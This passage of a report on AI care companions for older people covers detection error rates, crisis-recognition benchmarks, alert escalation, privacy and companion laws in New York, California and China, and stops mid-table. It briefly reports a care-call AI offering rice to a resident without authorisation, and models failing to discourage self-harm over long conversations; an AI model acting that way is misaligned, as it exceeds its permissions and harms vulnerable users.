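The 0.9% is the false-positive rate of CareCall's 2020 coronavirus version per turn of conversation, not per call. Lee and colleagues counted 257 false positives in 27,808 turns, which came from 13,904 calls. If each error fell in a different call, about 1.8% of calls produced one, which is close to the 2% assumed above. That version also had an easier task because it asked yes-or-no questions about fever and breathing symptoms. Older people tended to answer more freely, and the software had trouble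 classifying what they said. It missed only one reported symptom in three months, but Lee and colleagues don't say how many people reported symptoms, so readers can't calculate its sensitivity.

Whether 200 false alarms are too many depends on who has to deal with them. CareCall had roughly 30,000 users across 140 institutions in March 2025, according to *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*. If each user received one call a week, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce 600 false alarms a week, or about four per institution. A companion that checks everything its users say would produce far more. At an agency with 300 users who each have ten exchanges a day, the same rate per exchange would produce 60 false alarms a day.

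### How well current models recognise danger

The 95% sensitivity in the example is an assumption, and many current language models would probably fall short of it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages and decided what a good reply should contain. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of their criteria, weighted by importance, while the median model met 71.4%. On the criteria for recognising the crisis, the median was 82.5%, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 20.2%.

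Models were better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them.

Some of the best text replies would not suit a spoken companion. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, which would take about five minutes to read aloud to someone in distress. Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in 7.5% of attempts, which a lonely person speaking to a robot would experience as silence. The rate was 34.2% in the category of escalating agitation, but only 0.8% for planning suicide. Rein and colleagues think a filter was responsible, though they couldn't tell whether it was the model provider's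 or part of the gateway they used. The rate fell to 1.7% with Fable 5.1.

*GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests that are riskier for older people, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. A safe reply had to mention the age-related risk and avoid encouraging it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied safely to 89.8% of the requests, GPT-5.1 to 56.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 45.0% and GPT-4.1 mini to 22.6%. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 95.2% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly. This is a good argument for giving detection to a separate model that doesn't also have to keep a conversation going. When the researchers had a separate model check each request first and pass guidance to GPT-5.1, its share of safe replies rose to 91.7%.

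Delusions can make a user's distress harder to detect, at least for smaller models. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, was tested with users who were distressed and with users who were also deluded. During the most dangerous phase, it intervened in 37.2% of turns when the user was only distressed, but in only 8.3% when the user was also deluded. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did nothing to enable harm in the baseline test. Small models are cheap to run, so a maker might put one in a care companion. A user with dementia who is frightened because she believes strangers live in her attic would then be at particular risk.

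None of these tests gives separate results for a stroke in progress, sudden confusion or abuse by a carer. GrandGuard's medical category covers advice about medicines and physical activity. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), which tests crisis detection, covers domestic violence and child abuse but has no category for elder abuse. Confusion and abuse would be hard to detect even with a good model. A garbled transcript may come from a confused speaker or a noisy room, and a person abused by a carer may say nothing while the carer can hear.

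### Slow decline and long conversations

A woman says on each weekly check-in call that she is a bit tired and had toast for supper. Over two months she stops cooking, going out and finishing her sentences, but a system that scores each call separately never raises an alert because no single answer is alarming.

Detecting this means comparing her with her earlier self. The software could track how long her answers are, how many reminders she misses or how often her front door opens. Her voice may also help. *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech* (2026) suggests that check-in calls could alert care coordinators to changes in speech and language that signal growing loneliness. That idea comes from an analysis of interviews and still needs testing in a live service.

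If the software compares each week only with the month before, it may never detect enough change to trigger an alert when a person declines slowly, because the baseline falls too. Comparing each week with the person's first few months of use avoids this. Watching for trends also creates false alarms. If a service tracks ten measures for each of 1,000 people, and each measure has a 1% chance of looking unusual in any given week for no important reason, staff will receive about 100 false alarms a week.

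Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a simulated user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. The user gradually moved from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. The table gives the day on which each model first treated the messages as a sign of a possible mental health problem.

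| Model | First day |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never |

Each model went through the script only once, so small differences mean little, and several of these models already have successors. The gap between reacting on day 3 and never reacting is still striking. But an earlier reaction is not always better. Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's reaction premature because it told the user to step away from the chatbot as early as day 3. An older person who mentions strange noises at night, for example, might just have a new hearing aid. The two GPT-5.1 models eventually recognised the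 problem but never advised the user to take a break from them.

A long conversation history can also weaken a model's response to an obvious crisis. For *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues replayed conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. In the main test, which used much shorter histories, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the cases where it should have, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B did so in 5.0%.

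DistressBench is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Models scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on single messages. Rein and colleagues don't attribute the gap to length, because the longer conversations may have been harder for other reasons. Nearly all the longer conversations had three user messages, far fewer than a companion receives in a week.

A companion could avoid the effect of a long history by starting each conversation afresh, but it would lose the information it needs to detect slow decline. Summaries are a compromise between the two. ARC used a second model to summarise each session, including any safety signals, and fed earlier summaries into later sessions. Those sessions would lack anything the summaries left out. Keeping trends in an ordinary database of dates and counts, which a separate program could check without reading months of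 conversation, would be safer.

### Choosing which error to accept

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more real emergencies but also causes more false alarms. A better detector reduces this trade-off, but no threshold eliminates both missed emergencies and false alarms.

In tests by Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's omni-moderation was right about 98.9% of the prompts it flagged but caught only 5.7% of the risky ones. A version of Llama Guard 3 that they had trained on risks to older people caught 96.3%, and 96.1% of its flags were correct. Both filters seem precise because half of the test prompts were risky. If the same error rates applied to the 10,000 calls above, omni-moderation would raise about 6 false alarms but usually miss at least nine of the ten emergencies. The retrained filter would catch nearly all ten but raise about 390 false alarms.

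An alert is worth raising when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the probability that a call is a real emergency, *M* is the harm of missing one and *F* is the harm of a false alarm. This is true whenever *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). If an agency considers a missed emergency 200 times as bad as an unnecessary phone call, it should raise an alert whenever *p* exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. A false alarm does more harm if the alert sends an ambulance. If a missed emergency is then only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to about 4.8%. The rule works only if the software's scores are true probabilities, so that about 5% of the calls scored at 0.05 turn out to be emergencies.

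Software can estimate the probability of danger, *p*, but people have to decide how much weight to give the harm of a missed emergency, *M*, and the harm of a false alarm, *F*. A law can require a provider to look for signs of self-harm without setting either value. Staff time is only part of *F*. A woman who gets a worried phone call every time she jokes about dying may stop confiding in the companion, which would then miss the next real warning. A low threshold can even lead to more missed emergencies if false alarms take up so much time that staff stop reading alerts carefully.

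An agency can use different thresholds for different responses. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* separates people into those who may be in a suicidal crisis within hours, those whose risk is high enough to alert a clinician or supporter, and those who need no further action. A companion could also respond to a doubtful remark by asking what the user meant. If asking cleared up nine in ten of the 200 false alarms but led the companion to dismiss one in 20 real emergencies, about 30% of the remaining alerts would be real. But people don't always answer questions about suicide truthfully, so the companion should not treat a denial as proof of safety.

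Whoever sets the threshold also needs to know about missed emergencies, which leave no alert to count. The Star reports that Naver's service has flagged hundreds of emergencies, but that number doesn't show how many it missed. Listening to a random sample of calls that raised no alert would hardly help, since in the worked example only about one in 20,000 of them would involve an emergency. It would be more useful to review a user's earlier calls whenever that user is rushed to hospital or found dead.

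## Who answers an alert and what they can do

An alert helps only if somebody reads it in time and can act on it. The people who review CareCall's conversations can phone a user, but some cannot arrange even a lunch delivery, and it is unclear who reads the alerts at night. South Korea's national emergency-safety service, a separate programme, has a procedure for nights and weekends.

### From a phone call to a knock on the door

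After each CareCall conversation, software sorts what the person said into five topics (meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise) and marks each as positive, negative or unknown. It raises a separate emergency alert for symptoms such as dizziness, chest pain, high fever or difficulty breathing. Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, describe this system as it worked in 2022, when they interviewed its users, reviewers and developers.

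According to The Star, when an alert comes in, such as the red "pain around the chest", a social worker reviews the transcript and the recording. The recording can show whether the user was gasping or just grumbling, which the transcript can't. The worker then phones the user. If the call doesn't resolve the concern, she contacts local officials, who can send someone to the user's home.

Chung Yun-hee, the woman with the hernia, got help within hours this way, but she was lucky that her phone rang while she was being sick. CareCall rings people only once or twice a week. If someone who falls ill can answer the phone for only six hours, a weekly call has about a 1 in 28 chance of coming in that time. A user with mild dementia who got lost while she was out was also lucky. The Star reports that she answered her scheduled call, and officials were then able to find her.

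Reviewers also have to deal with what the AI says. The service once offered, without authorisation, to send bags of rice to a resident who was short of money. A detector that looks for medical symptoms is not designed to flag that conversation. A person reading the transcript would notice that the resident may not have enough to eat, and that somebody must now honour or withdraw the offer.

The developers had worried about such promises from the start. Early versions invited users to go hiking or to a karaoke bar, and the team had to teach the system to turn down similar invitations from users. The system also once told someone, "Hope you stay healthy not to burden your family," a remark for which a person, not the system, has to apologize.

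### What reviewers have the power to do

For a three-month pilot in 2022, Seoul hired 14 part-time workers to review automated calls with 301 middle-aged people who lived alone, most of them on very low incomes. The reviewers whom Jo and colleagues interviewed worked 16 hours a week and looked after 20 to 28 people each. One reviewer with 26 users doubted that she could have phoned them all twice a week herself, because she thought a human call could easily last 30 minutes. Those calls would have taken 26 hours a week, ten more than she worked. The automated calls lasted two or three minutes, so she could listen to all 52 in under three hours and spend the rest of her time on the people who worried her.

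The pilot may not have saved the city any work. If all 14 reviewers worked the same hours, they spent about 45 minutes per user each week. Seoul also kept the check-up calls that most of these people already received from welfare, health or emergency officers, so the pilot increased the total human work.

A reviewer's job determined what she could do with an alert. Users in Seoul asked for lunch deliveries, help with medical bills and someone to go with them to the doctor. The part-time reviewers worked outside the city's welfare departments and could only pass these requests on. "I felt really bad, but I couldn't help," one said. In some other municipalities, welfare officers reviewed the calls and, when they noticed that a user wanted free lunches, enrolled the person in the programme. An agency that can choose its reviewers would therefore do well to pick people who can arrange services,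 although the developers feared overloading them; some users had asked CareCall to get a refrigerator or a fan repaired.

The widest gap between what users expected of CareCall and what it did concerned emergencies. Many users wanted it to detect a crisis and call an ambulance by itself, including one man who had had a stroke the previous year and was afraid of having another while alone. The developers did not trust the detection enough to promise this, because a single missed case would break the promise. They decided that the product was "NOT for actively sending help in emergency situations". A user who doesn't know this may think the call protects him more than it does, and put off getting an alarm pendant.

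Naver later gave CareCall a memory of earlier calls. Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 66 people who used this version with 81 who used the version without memory. Those with memory disclosed more detail about their health, which gives a reviewer more information. The comparison comes from ordinary use in the programme, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Repeated questions about chronic conditions made some people less engaged. Others worried about the privacy of sensitive health topics.

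### Nights and weekends

The two studies by Jo and colleagues and Naver's evaluation do not identify anyone who reads CareCall's alerts outside working hours. An alert that arrives at 5 p.m. on a Friday could go unread for 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Because the service sets the call times, an agency could reduce this risk by scheduling calls for weekday mornings.

The national emergency-safety service's official guide, *2026년 독거노인 장애인 응급안전안심서비스 사업안내* (2026), assigns the first response to a central monitoring centre from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. and all day on days off. When an alert comes in, an operator rings the person's mobile, then the landline, then the device in the home, trying at least two of these. If the person is safe, the operator closes the case. In a real emergency, the operator checks that the 119 service is sending a crew and rings the person again one to two hours later. A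 local worker follows up on the next working day.

The device also contacts 119 automatically when someone presses its red button, unless the person cancels after a spoken warning. An automated call now makes the first safety check in homes with the newest equipment. A worker takes over if the call fails, but this rule doesn't cover a confused person who answers and says she is fine.

### Four ways to answer

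The main ways to respond to danger differ in speed, cost and privacy, and each fails in its own way.

| Arrangement | Speed | Cost | Privacy | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis number shown to the user | Immediate, if she rings it | Almost nothing | She decides what to tell and to whom | She is unconscious, confused or unwilling to ring |
| Message to family | Seconds to send, but a sleeping relative may not see it for hours | Almost nothing | Relatives learn that something is wrong, and perhaps why | The phone is on silent, or she has no relatives nearby |
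| Staffed response centre | Minutes, at any hour | Wages around the clock | A stranger hears about the emergency but little else | The operator doesn't know her and can't enter her home |
| Human who reviews every conversation | Hours or days, unless someone listens live | Usually the highest | Somebody can hear everything she says | Reviewers fall behind or are off duty |

A crisis number doesn't help someone who has fallen at home, but it may be the only option that a person with suicidal thoughts will accept if she doesn't want her children to know. Messages to family work best for people with attentive relatives, which many users of public programmes don't have. Jo and colleagues cite research showing that people on low incomes who live alone tend to have fewer people to turn to in an emergency.

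A response centre costs much less per user when many towns share it. Keeping one operator on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time workers once holidays and illness are included. The national guide sets pay for local emergency workers at about 2.16 million won a month, so five people on that salary would cost roughly 10.8 million won a month, before any extra pay for nights. For an agency with 300 users, that is 36,000 won per user per month, nearly three times what Chungju pays for its entire app service. With 10,000 users, it is about 1,100 won, though a centre that size might need more than one operator on a busy night.

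Reviewing every conversation is realistic for CareCall only because the calls are short. If 300 users each talked to a tabletop robot for three hours a day, reviewing the 900 hours of daily recordings would take more than 110 people working eight-hour shifts. A home companion therefore needs both software to select what a human reviews and a response centre for anything urgent.

### A ladder for two in the morning

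Suppose Ruth, who is 84 and lives alone, wakes at 2 a.m. and tells her companion that she feels dizzy and is getting up for water. Soon afterwards it asks whether she is back in bed, and she doesn't answer. An escalation ladder sets out who acts next and how long each person has before the problem passes to someone else.

| Time | Person responsible | Action | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
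| 2:00 | Ruth | The companion asks again, more loudly, and tells her that it will call for help | 2 minutes |
| 2:02 | Daniel, the operator on duty | He speaks to her through the device, then rings her mobile and landline | 5 minutes |
| 2:07 | Marta, a neighbour with a key | Daniel rings Marta, who goes to check on Ruth | 10 minutes |
| 2:17 | Daniel | He calls an ambulance and tells the crew how to get in | Until the crew is with Ruth |
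| 9:00 | Priya, Ruth's social worker | She visits or calls the hospital, finds out what happened and corrects any fault in the ladder | Noon |

With these limits, Daniel calls an ambulance no later than 17 minutes after Ruth stops answering. If each of the first three steps allowed half an hour, he would not call one until 3:30. He should also skip steps when he has reason to. If Ruth had mentioned chest pain, or a sensor had detected a fall, he would call the ambulance at 2:02 and ring Marta while it was coming. If Marta doesn't pick up, he shouldn't wait out her ten minutes.

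Ruth's daughter, Helen, is missing from the table because she lives two hours away. The ladder should rank people by how quickly they can reach Ruth, which may not match how close their relationship with her is. Daniel can ring Helen once he has something to tell her. A step counts as complete only when a person has agreed to act, since a delivered text doesn't show that anyone has read it. Each person needs a deputy, because Marta goes on holiday and Priya has days off.

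The trigger needs as much thought as the steps. People who stop answering at 2 a.m. have usually fallen asleep, so if every silence started the ladder, Daniel would wake Ruth several nights a week. Here it starts because she reported a symptom and then stopped answering. The times are only an illustration, and an agency where ambulances are slow might call one sooner. The agency could also rehearse the ladder with Ruth in the daytime, when a wrong phone number or a key that doesn't fit would do no harm.

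### One programme that joined the parts

The six-month smart-speaker programme in Pyeongchang, a rural Korean county, combined several of these arrangements. It included the speakers' daily questions, the emergency centre, and five automated phone calls to each participant about health and daily functioning. Staff at the public health centre reviewed the call results once a month.

Jang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the programme would relieve the participants' carers, mostly their children or spouses. The carers' average score on a burden scale of 0 to 88 fell only from 17.1 to 16.2, a change that could be due to chance. They had little room to improve, because any score up to 20 counts as little or no burden. The programme might do more for carers who are close to exhaustion, but this study can't show that.

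Answers to one of the scale's 22 questions did change clearly. Carers felt less strongly that they were the only person their relative could depend on (a drop of 0.43 on a five-point item, p = 0.003). Knowing that somebody else will answer at night could plausibly have this effect. But with 22 questions, one is fairly likely to show a striking change by chance, and this result would narrowly fail a standard correction for that. The older people's depression, anxiety and quality of life also improved. The study had no control group, so some or all of these changes might have happened anyway.

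### What the family may know

Some users in the Seoul focus groups liked confiding in something that wasn't a person. One felt more comfortable with the AI "because it's not a human and doesn't have feelings". But a human reviewer could listen to recordings of their calls. The participants had given informed consent, but someone describing a sleepless night months after signing the form may not be thinking about the reviewer. A short reminder at the start of each call would make it clearer that a person could listen, though it might also lead people to say less.

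Whether to tell the family is a separate question, because an adult who can make her own decisions is entitled to keep her drinking, her debts and her opinions of relatives private. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) cites research in which older people saw AI assistants as a way to get help with subjects they might not want to raise with relatives or doctors, such as sex, drug use and dementia. The participants also suggested sharing data only with those who need to know it.

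An emergency message can follow the same principle. Marta needs to know that Ruth isn't answering and that she felt dizzy, but she doesn't need the transcript. When Ruth enrols, she could agree to this limited sharing in an emergency and refuse all other sharing. She should also be able to name people the service must never contact. If a nephew is taking her money, an alert about it must not go to him.

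Deciding what to share becomes harder when a user can no longer understand what she is agreeing to. Somebody else then has to choose for her, and safety may justify telling a carer more, for instance that she has started going out at night. But people rarely lose every ability at once. A woman who can't manage her medication may still be certain that she doesn't want her son to hear her talk about his father.

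LaRubbio and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which older people considered illustrated scenarios of this kind. The participants wanted to keep control for as long as possible and have the assistant share more if their health declined. A user could make some of these decisions in advance. Ruth might decide that if a doctor diagnoses her with dementia, the assistant should tell Helen about missed medicine but still keep Ruth's conversations private.

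Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* that people who agree in advance to share information about themselves can feel differently once the sharing starts. They showed 12 relatives and two older women AI-written summaries of an older person's day. Neither woman objected to sharing such information, and one called herself "an open book". The researchers then put 33 sensors in the apartment of a healthy 81-year-old American woman and gave her a smartwatch. For three months, her son received a daily summary written by a language model. She had about an hour each morning to delete sentences or stop the summary, and if she did nothing, it went to him.

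She too had been willing to share everything, and she deleted only ten sentences in three months, but the way the summaries portrayed her bothered her. One described her as "mostly sedentary", which matched the sensor data, but the sensors recorded far more of her time in the kitchen than of her walks with the dog. When she felt miserable with a cough, the summary called her "restful", so she wrote to her son herself. After the system wrongly reported a nap during a doctor's appointment, she suggested that it just report that "mom woke up the a.m. Alive!"

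She also worried that comments about her heart rate would alarm him. He found them interesting rather than alarming, but the two seldom talked about such things, so she did not know this. At one point he wondered whether the summaries lacked detail because his mother was deleting it.

This was one healthy woman on good terms with her son, and researchers checked most of the summaries before she saw them. More dependent users, or families in conflict, might have a much harder time. Sending the summary unless the user objects makes sense if she has collapsed and can't approve it, but it gives no privacy to a woman with dementia who has forgotten that the summaries exist. For her, a single line confirming that she is up might be enough on an ordinary day.

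### People who never pick up

The arrangements above assume that the person takes part, and some people who sign up never do. *Who is left behind?*, by Choi, Khor and colleagues, studied 2,990 people in Jeongeup, a rural part of South Korea, who had agreed to use CareCall. Each received 12 or 13 calls over three months, and about 335 of them (11.2%) answered none.

People who had lower incomes, had more difficulty with everyday activities or lived with others were more likely never to answer. Answering was more common among people who were older, lived alone or had more symptoms of depression, and less common among smartphone owners. How often people were in touch with family and friends made no clear difference.

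The calls therefore seem to suit many of the people they were designed for, but they miss some who are poor or disabled. The study doesn't explain why. A woman with bad hips may not reach the phone before it stops ringing, and letting it ring for longer would help her. Someone with a smartphone may see an unfamiliar number and suspect a scam, in which case saving the number under a familiar name might reassure them.

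In most places that used CareCall in 2022, officials contacted anyone who missed a certain number of calls in a row, according to Jo and colleagues. In Jeongeup, such a rule would have put all 335 people on the list for contact within weeks. A worker who visited ten a day would need nearly seven working weeks to see them all, and most would probably be safe. The visits would still be worthwhile if the worker then arranged a different kind of check for people whom the calls don't suit. Otherwise, those people would still be recorded as protected even though nobody ever heard from them.

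Figures for enrolled users also leave out people who never joined. In Pyeongchang, Jang and colleagues identified 556 people who were frail enough for the programme and either lived alone or received medical aid. Of these, 250 refused, and the researchers excluded another 128 for hearing loss, 59 for cognitive impairment and 19 because they had less than a year to live. The remaining 100, fewer than one in five, answered between 92% and 100% of their automated calls. A county that offered the service to everyone should expect a much lower rate.

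### Do the calls replace visits?

Critics fear that agencies will use automated calls as a reason to send fewer people. A visitor can notice an empty fridge or a bruise that nobody would mention on the phone, and for some users the human contact matters most. One Seoul reviewer said a few people cried when she called, because they would not otherwise have spoken to anyone that day.

Human contact is not always better, though. One man in the Seoul study preferred the AI because the officers who rang him asked one or two questions and hung up. Another participant felt sorry for an officer who had to phone at the weekend, apparently because she had run out of time during the week.

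Supporters reply that automation frees staff to spend more time with those at greatest risk. Some evidence for this comes from a pilot in Seoul, where one reviewer said she concentrated on the users she was concerned about and worried less about those with jobs and friends. But the pilot had extra staff and kept its human calls, so it doesn't show what happens when a council is trying to save money.

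Naver's evaluation is weaker support than it appears. According to the evaluation, staff move the time they save on phone calls to other welfare and health work, but the published results measure only the time saved. The evaluation also counts a reduction in home visits as a benefit, valuing the 750 hours saved at about 13.4 million won, based on the hourly wage it uses for phone work. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, but the results don't show whether the people who lost them were at low or high risk.

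The rules of the national emergency-safety service provide the clearest evidence that automated calls can replace human contact. Its priority users, who may include people with dementia or at risk of suicide, should normally get a phone call every month and a visit every three months. For anyone with the newest equipment, the official guide allows automated calls to replace all but one of the twelve yearly phone calls, and a video call to replace one of the four visits. A priority user could therefore go from 16 human contacts a year to five: one phone call, one video call and three visits. These are minimums, and a conscientious worker may well do more, but a stretched agency could make this cut without breaking any rule.

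Seoul National University's trial can't settle the dispute because both of its groups keep their usual visits and calls from care staff. A council could learn more from its own records by counting each user's visits and human phone calls in the six months before the automated calls began and in the six months after. If the supporters are right, people at the highest risk should be getting more of both than before.

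## What the law requires of providers

Most laws on AI companions address the risk that a user will mistake the machine for a person and the risk that a user will talk about suicide and get no help. New York, California and China have rules on both. None of them sets a deadline for answering an alert, and only China's rules could plausibly apply when a user falls.

Suppose Edith is 82, lives alone and has a tabletop companion in her kitchen. It asks every morning how she is feeling, remembers her bad knee, reminds her to take her heart tablets and can message her daughter. Its provider's legal duties to her depend heavily on where she lives.

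### New York's companion law

Article 47 of New York's General Business Law took effect on 5 November 2025. It made New York the first state to regulate AI companions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. Under the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a system is covered only if it retains information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

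Edith's companion meets all three, and ElliQ almost certainly does too. ElliQ starts conversations and remembers preferences (Hoodline, 2026), and it asks users about their day and well-being. A robot marketed as a companion doesn't fall under the law's exemptions, which cover customer-service systems, businesses' internal tools, and products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

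New York's Office for the Aging gives out ElliQ free through local agencies, and Article 47 doesn't exempt companions that a public programme supplies. Its duties apply to the "operator", meaning any person, partnership, association, firm or business entity that operates or provides the companion. Intuition Robotics fits that definition, and a charity that lends out the robots might, but a state office doesn't obviously fit it.

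The law would not cover a device that only announces when to take tablets, which seems reasonable. But it also would not cover a companion that remembered everything and talked for hours, as long as the companion waited for Edith to bring up her feelings.

One of the operator's two main duties is to tell Edith, aloud or in writing, that she is not communicating with a human. This notice is due at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The rule suits an app better than a robot that is in the room all day. If Edith's chats at breakfast, lunch and supper are separate interactions, one notice in the morning is enough. If the whole day from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. is one interaction, she should get five.

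The enacted text doesn't require the notice to state that the AI is a program unable to feel human emotions, although Morrison Foerster describe it that way. So a companion could tell Edith that it isn't human and then say that it missed her.

The second duty is to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the companion detects them, it must refer Edith to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The law doesn't require anyone to call her or tell her daughter. The attorney general can seek a court order to stop the violation and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Article 47 doesn't give Edith a right to sue.

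### Why an 82-year-old may need an age check

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, Article 48, to protect children from chatbots. It will affect Edith too, because its restrictions apply until the operator establishes that a user is an adult.

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature, several of which are central to how a care companion works. Without an age check, Edith's companion couldn't ask unprompted how she feels or imply that it has a personal relationship with her. It also couldn't use anything she had told it about her health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Even tablet reminders that Edith set up herself last week might be illegal.

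Until the attorney general issues rules, an operator may accept a user's own statement of her age only if she says she is a minor, so a user's statement that she is 82 isn't enough. The operator must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. An agency that enrols only older people already knows their ages, but it is unclear from the bill whether the maker may rely on the agency's records. The maker would be wise to ask, because the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation.

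Once the operator has confirmed her age, Article 48 no longer restricts what the companion may do with her. For example, the ban on encouraging users to isolate themselves or keep conversations secret no longer applies, though it would be a valuable protection for an isolated adult.

The law's starting date is uncertain. The bill and Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) give 1 January 2027, but the attorney general's office expects the law to take effect in June 2027, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) suggests that a memo attached to the governor's approval may explain the difference. Makers would be safer preparing for January.

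### California and the other states

California's SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship. The operator must give a notice that the chatbot is a machine only if it could lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human. Morrison Foerster's summary presents this second test as deciding which systems the law covers, but in the statute it determines only whether the notice is required. The law probably covers Edith's robot but may never require it to tell her that it is a machine, because a reasonable person would probably not mistake it for a human. An automated phone call in a natural voice would be more likely to need the notice.

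Like New York, California requires a protocol for suicidal talk and a referral to a crisis service. It also requires operators to publish the protocol on their websites. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The recurring reminder to take a break is required only when the operator knows the user is a minor, so the requirement wouldn't apply to Edith.

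From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how many crisis referrals they made. That count alone won't show how many crises a companion missed or how many of its alarms were false.

Much of the new state law is about children. Levy reports that in September 2026 California's governor signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. Other states regulate disclosure. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* lists Maine and Utah as having laws against passing chatbots off as human.

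States have also relied on general consumer law. In October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. Earlier, a coalition of attorneys general asked 13 businesses for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, and asked them to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's list of recipients includes OpenAI, Meta and Replika, but not Intuition Robotics. In November 2026 New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, although its stated priorities include scams, privacy and the largest developers as well as companions.

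### China's duties to older users

China regulates companions in more detail. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services offered to the public that simulate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction, including care and companionship. Edith's companion would clearly count if she lived in Hefei. The Measures also encourage providers to expand into companionship for older people, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026).

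China's interim regulations, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), include rules on dependence, which the New York and California laws lack. Providers must not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence and harm their real relationships. They also must not make replacing social contact an objective of the service. The first rule appears to apply only when a relationship is harmed. If Edith stopped ringing her sister because the companion flattered her, the provider might have broken the rule, but the same flattery would be harder to punish if she had no relatives or friends.

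Providers must collect necessary information when a user registers, such as the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact. If Edith clearly expresses an intention to kill herself, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must take steps to help and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. The same duty covers other extreme situations that threaten life or health. It would probably apply if Edith told the companion that she had fallen and couldn't get up. But the duty begins only when the provider discovers the danger, so it would help her much less if she were unconscious.

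When a user has been on an AI companion for two hours without a break, China's rules require the provider to remind them to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties this reminder to signs of dependence, but Geopolitechs' translation and the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation both apply it to every user. When a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must give a different reminder, that the content comes from an AI. There is no good evidence that either reminder reduces dependence.

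If Edith asks the companion to stop, by voice or otherwise, it must stop promptly and not try to keep her talking. A provider that plans to end the service must tell users in advance. The Measures don't specify how far in advance, so a day's notice might comply even though an agency could need weeks to replace the companion's functions.

For older users, providers must also give guidance on healthy use, display safety warnings prominently and respond promptly to questions and requests for help. These duties are vague. Dong and Wang (2026), in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, criticise the Measures for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and propose also considering mental condition. Under the current text, Edith gets these extra protections even if her mind is sharp, while a 52-year-old man with early-onset dementia doesn't.

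China's fines are modest. They range from about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or for refusing to correct one, and reach about $30,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health. New York's maximum penalty, which accrues daily, would exceed $30,000 on the third day. Chinese regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, and they require a safety assessment at launch, however few users the provider has.

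### From the Chinese draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft was stricter in several ways that would have affected Edith. The table compares the two versions, with article numbers in brackets.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
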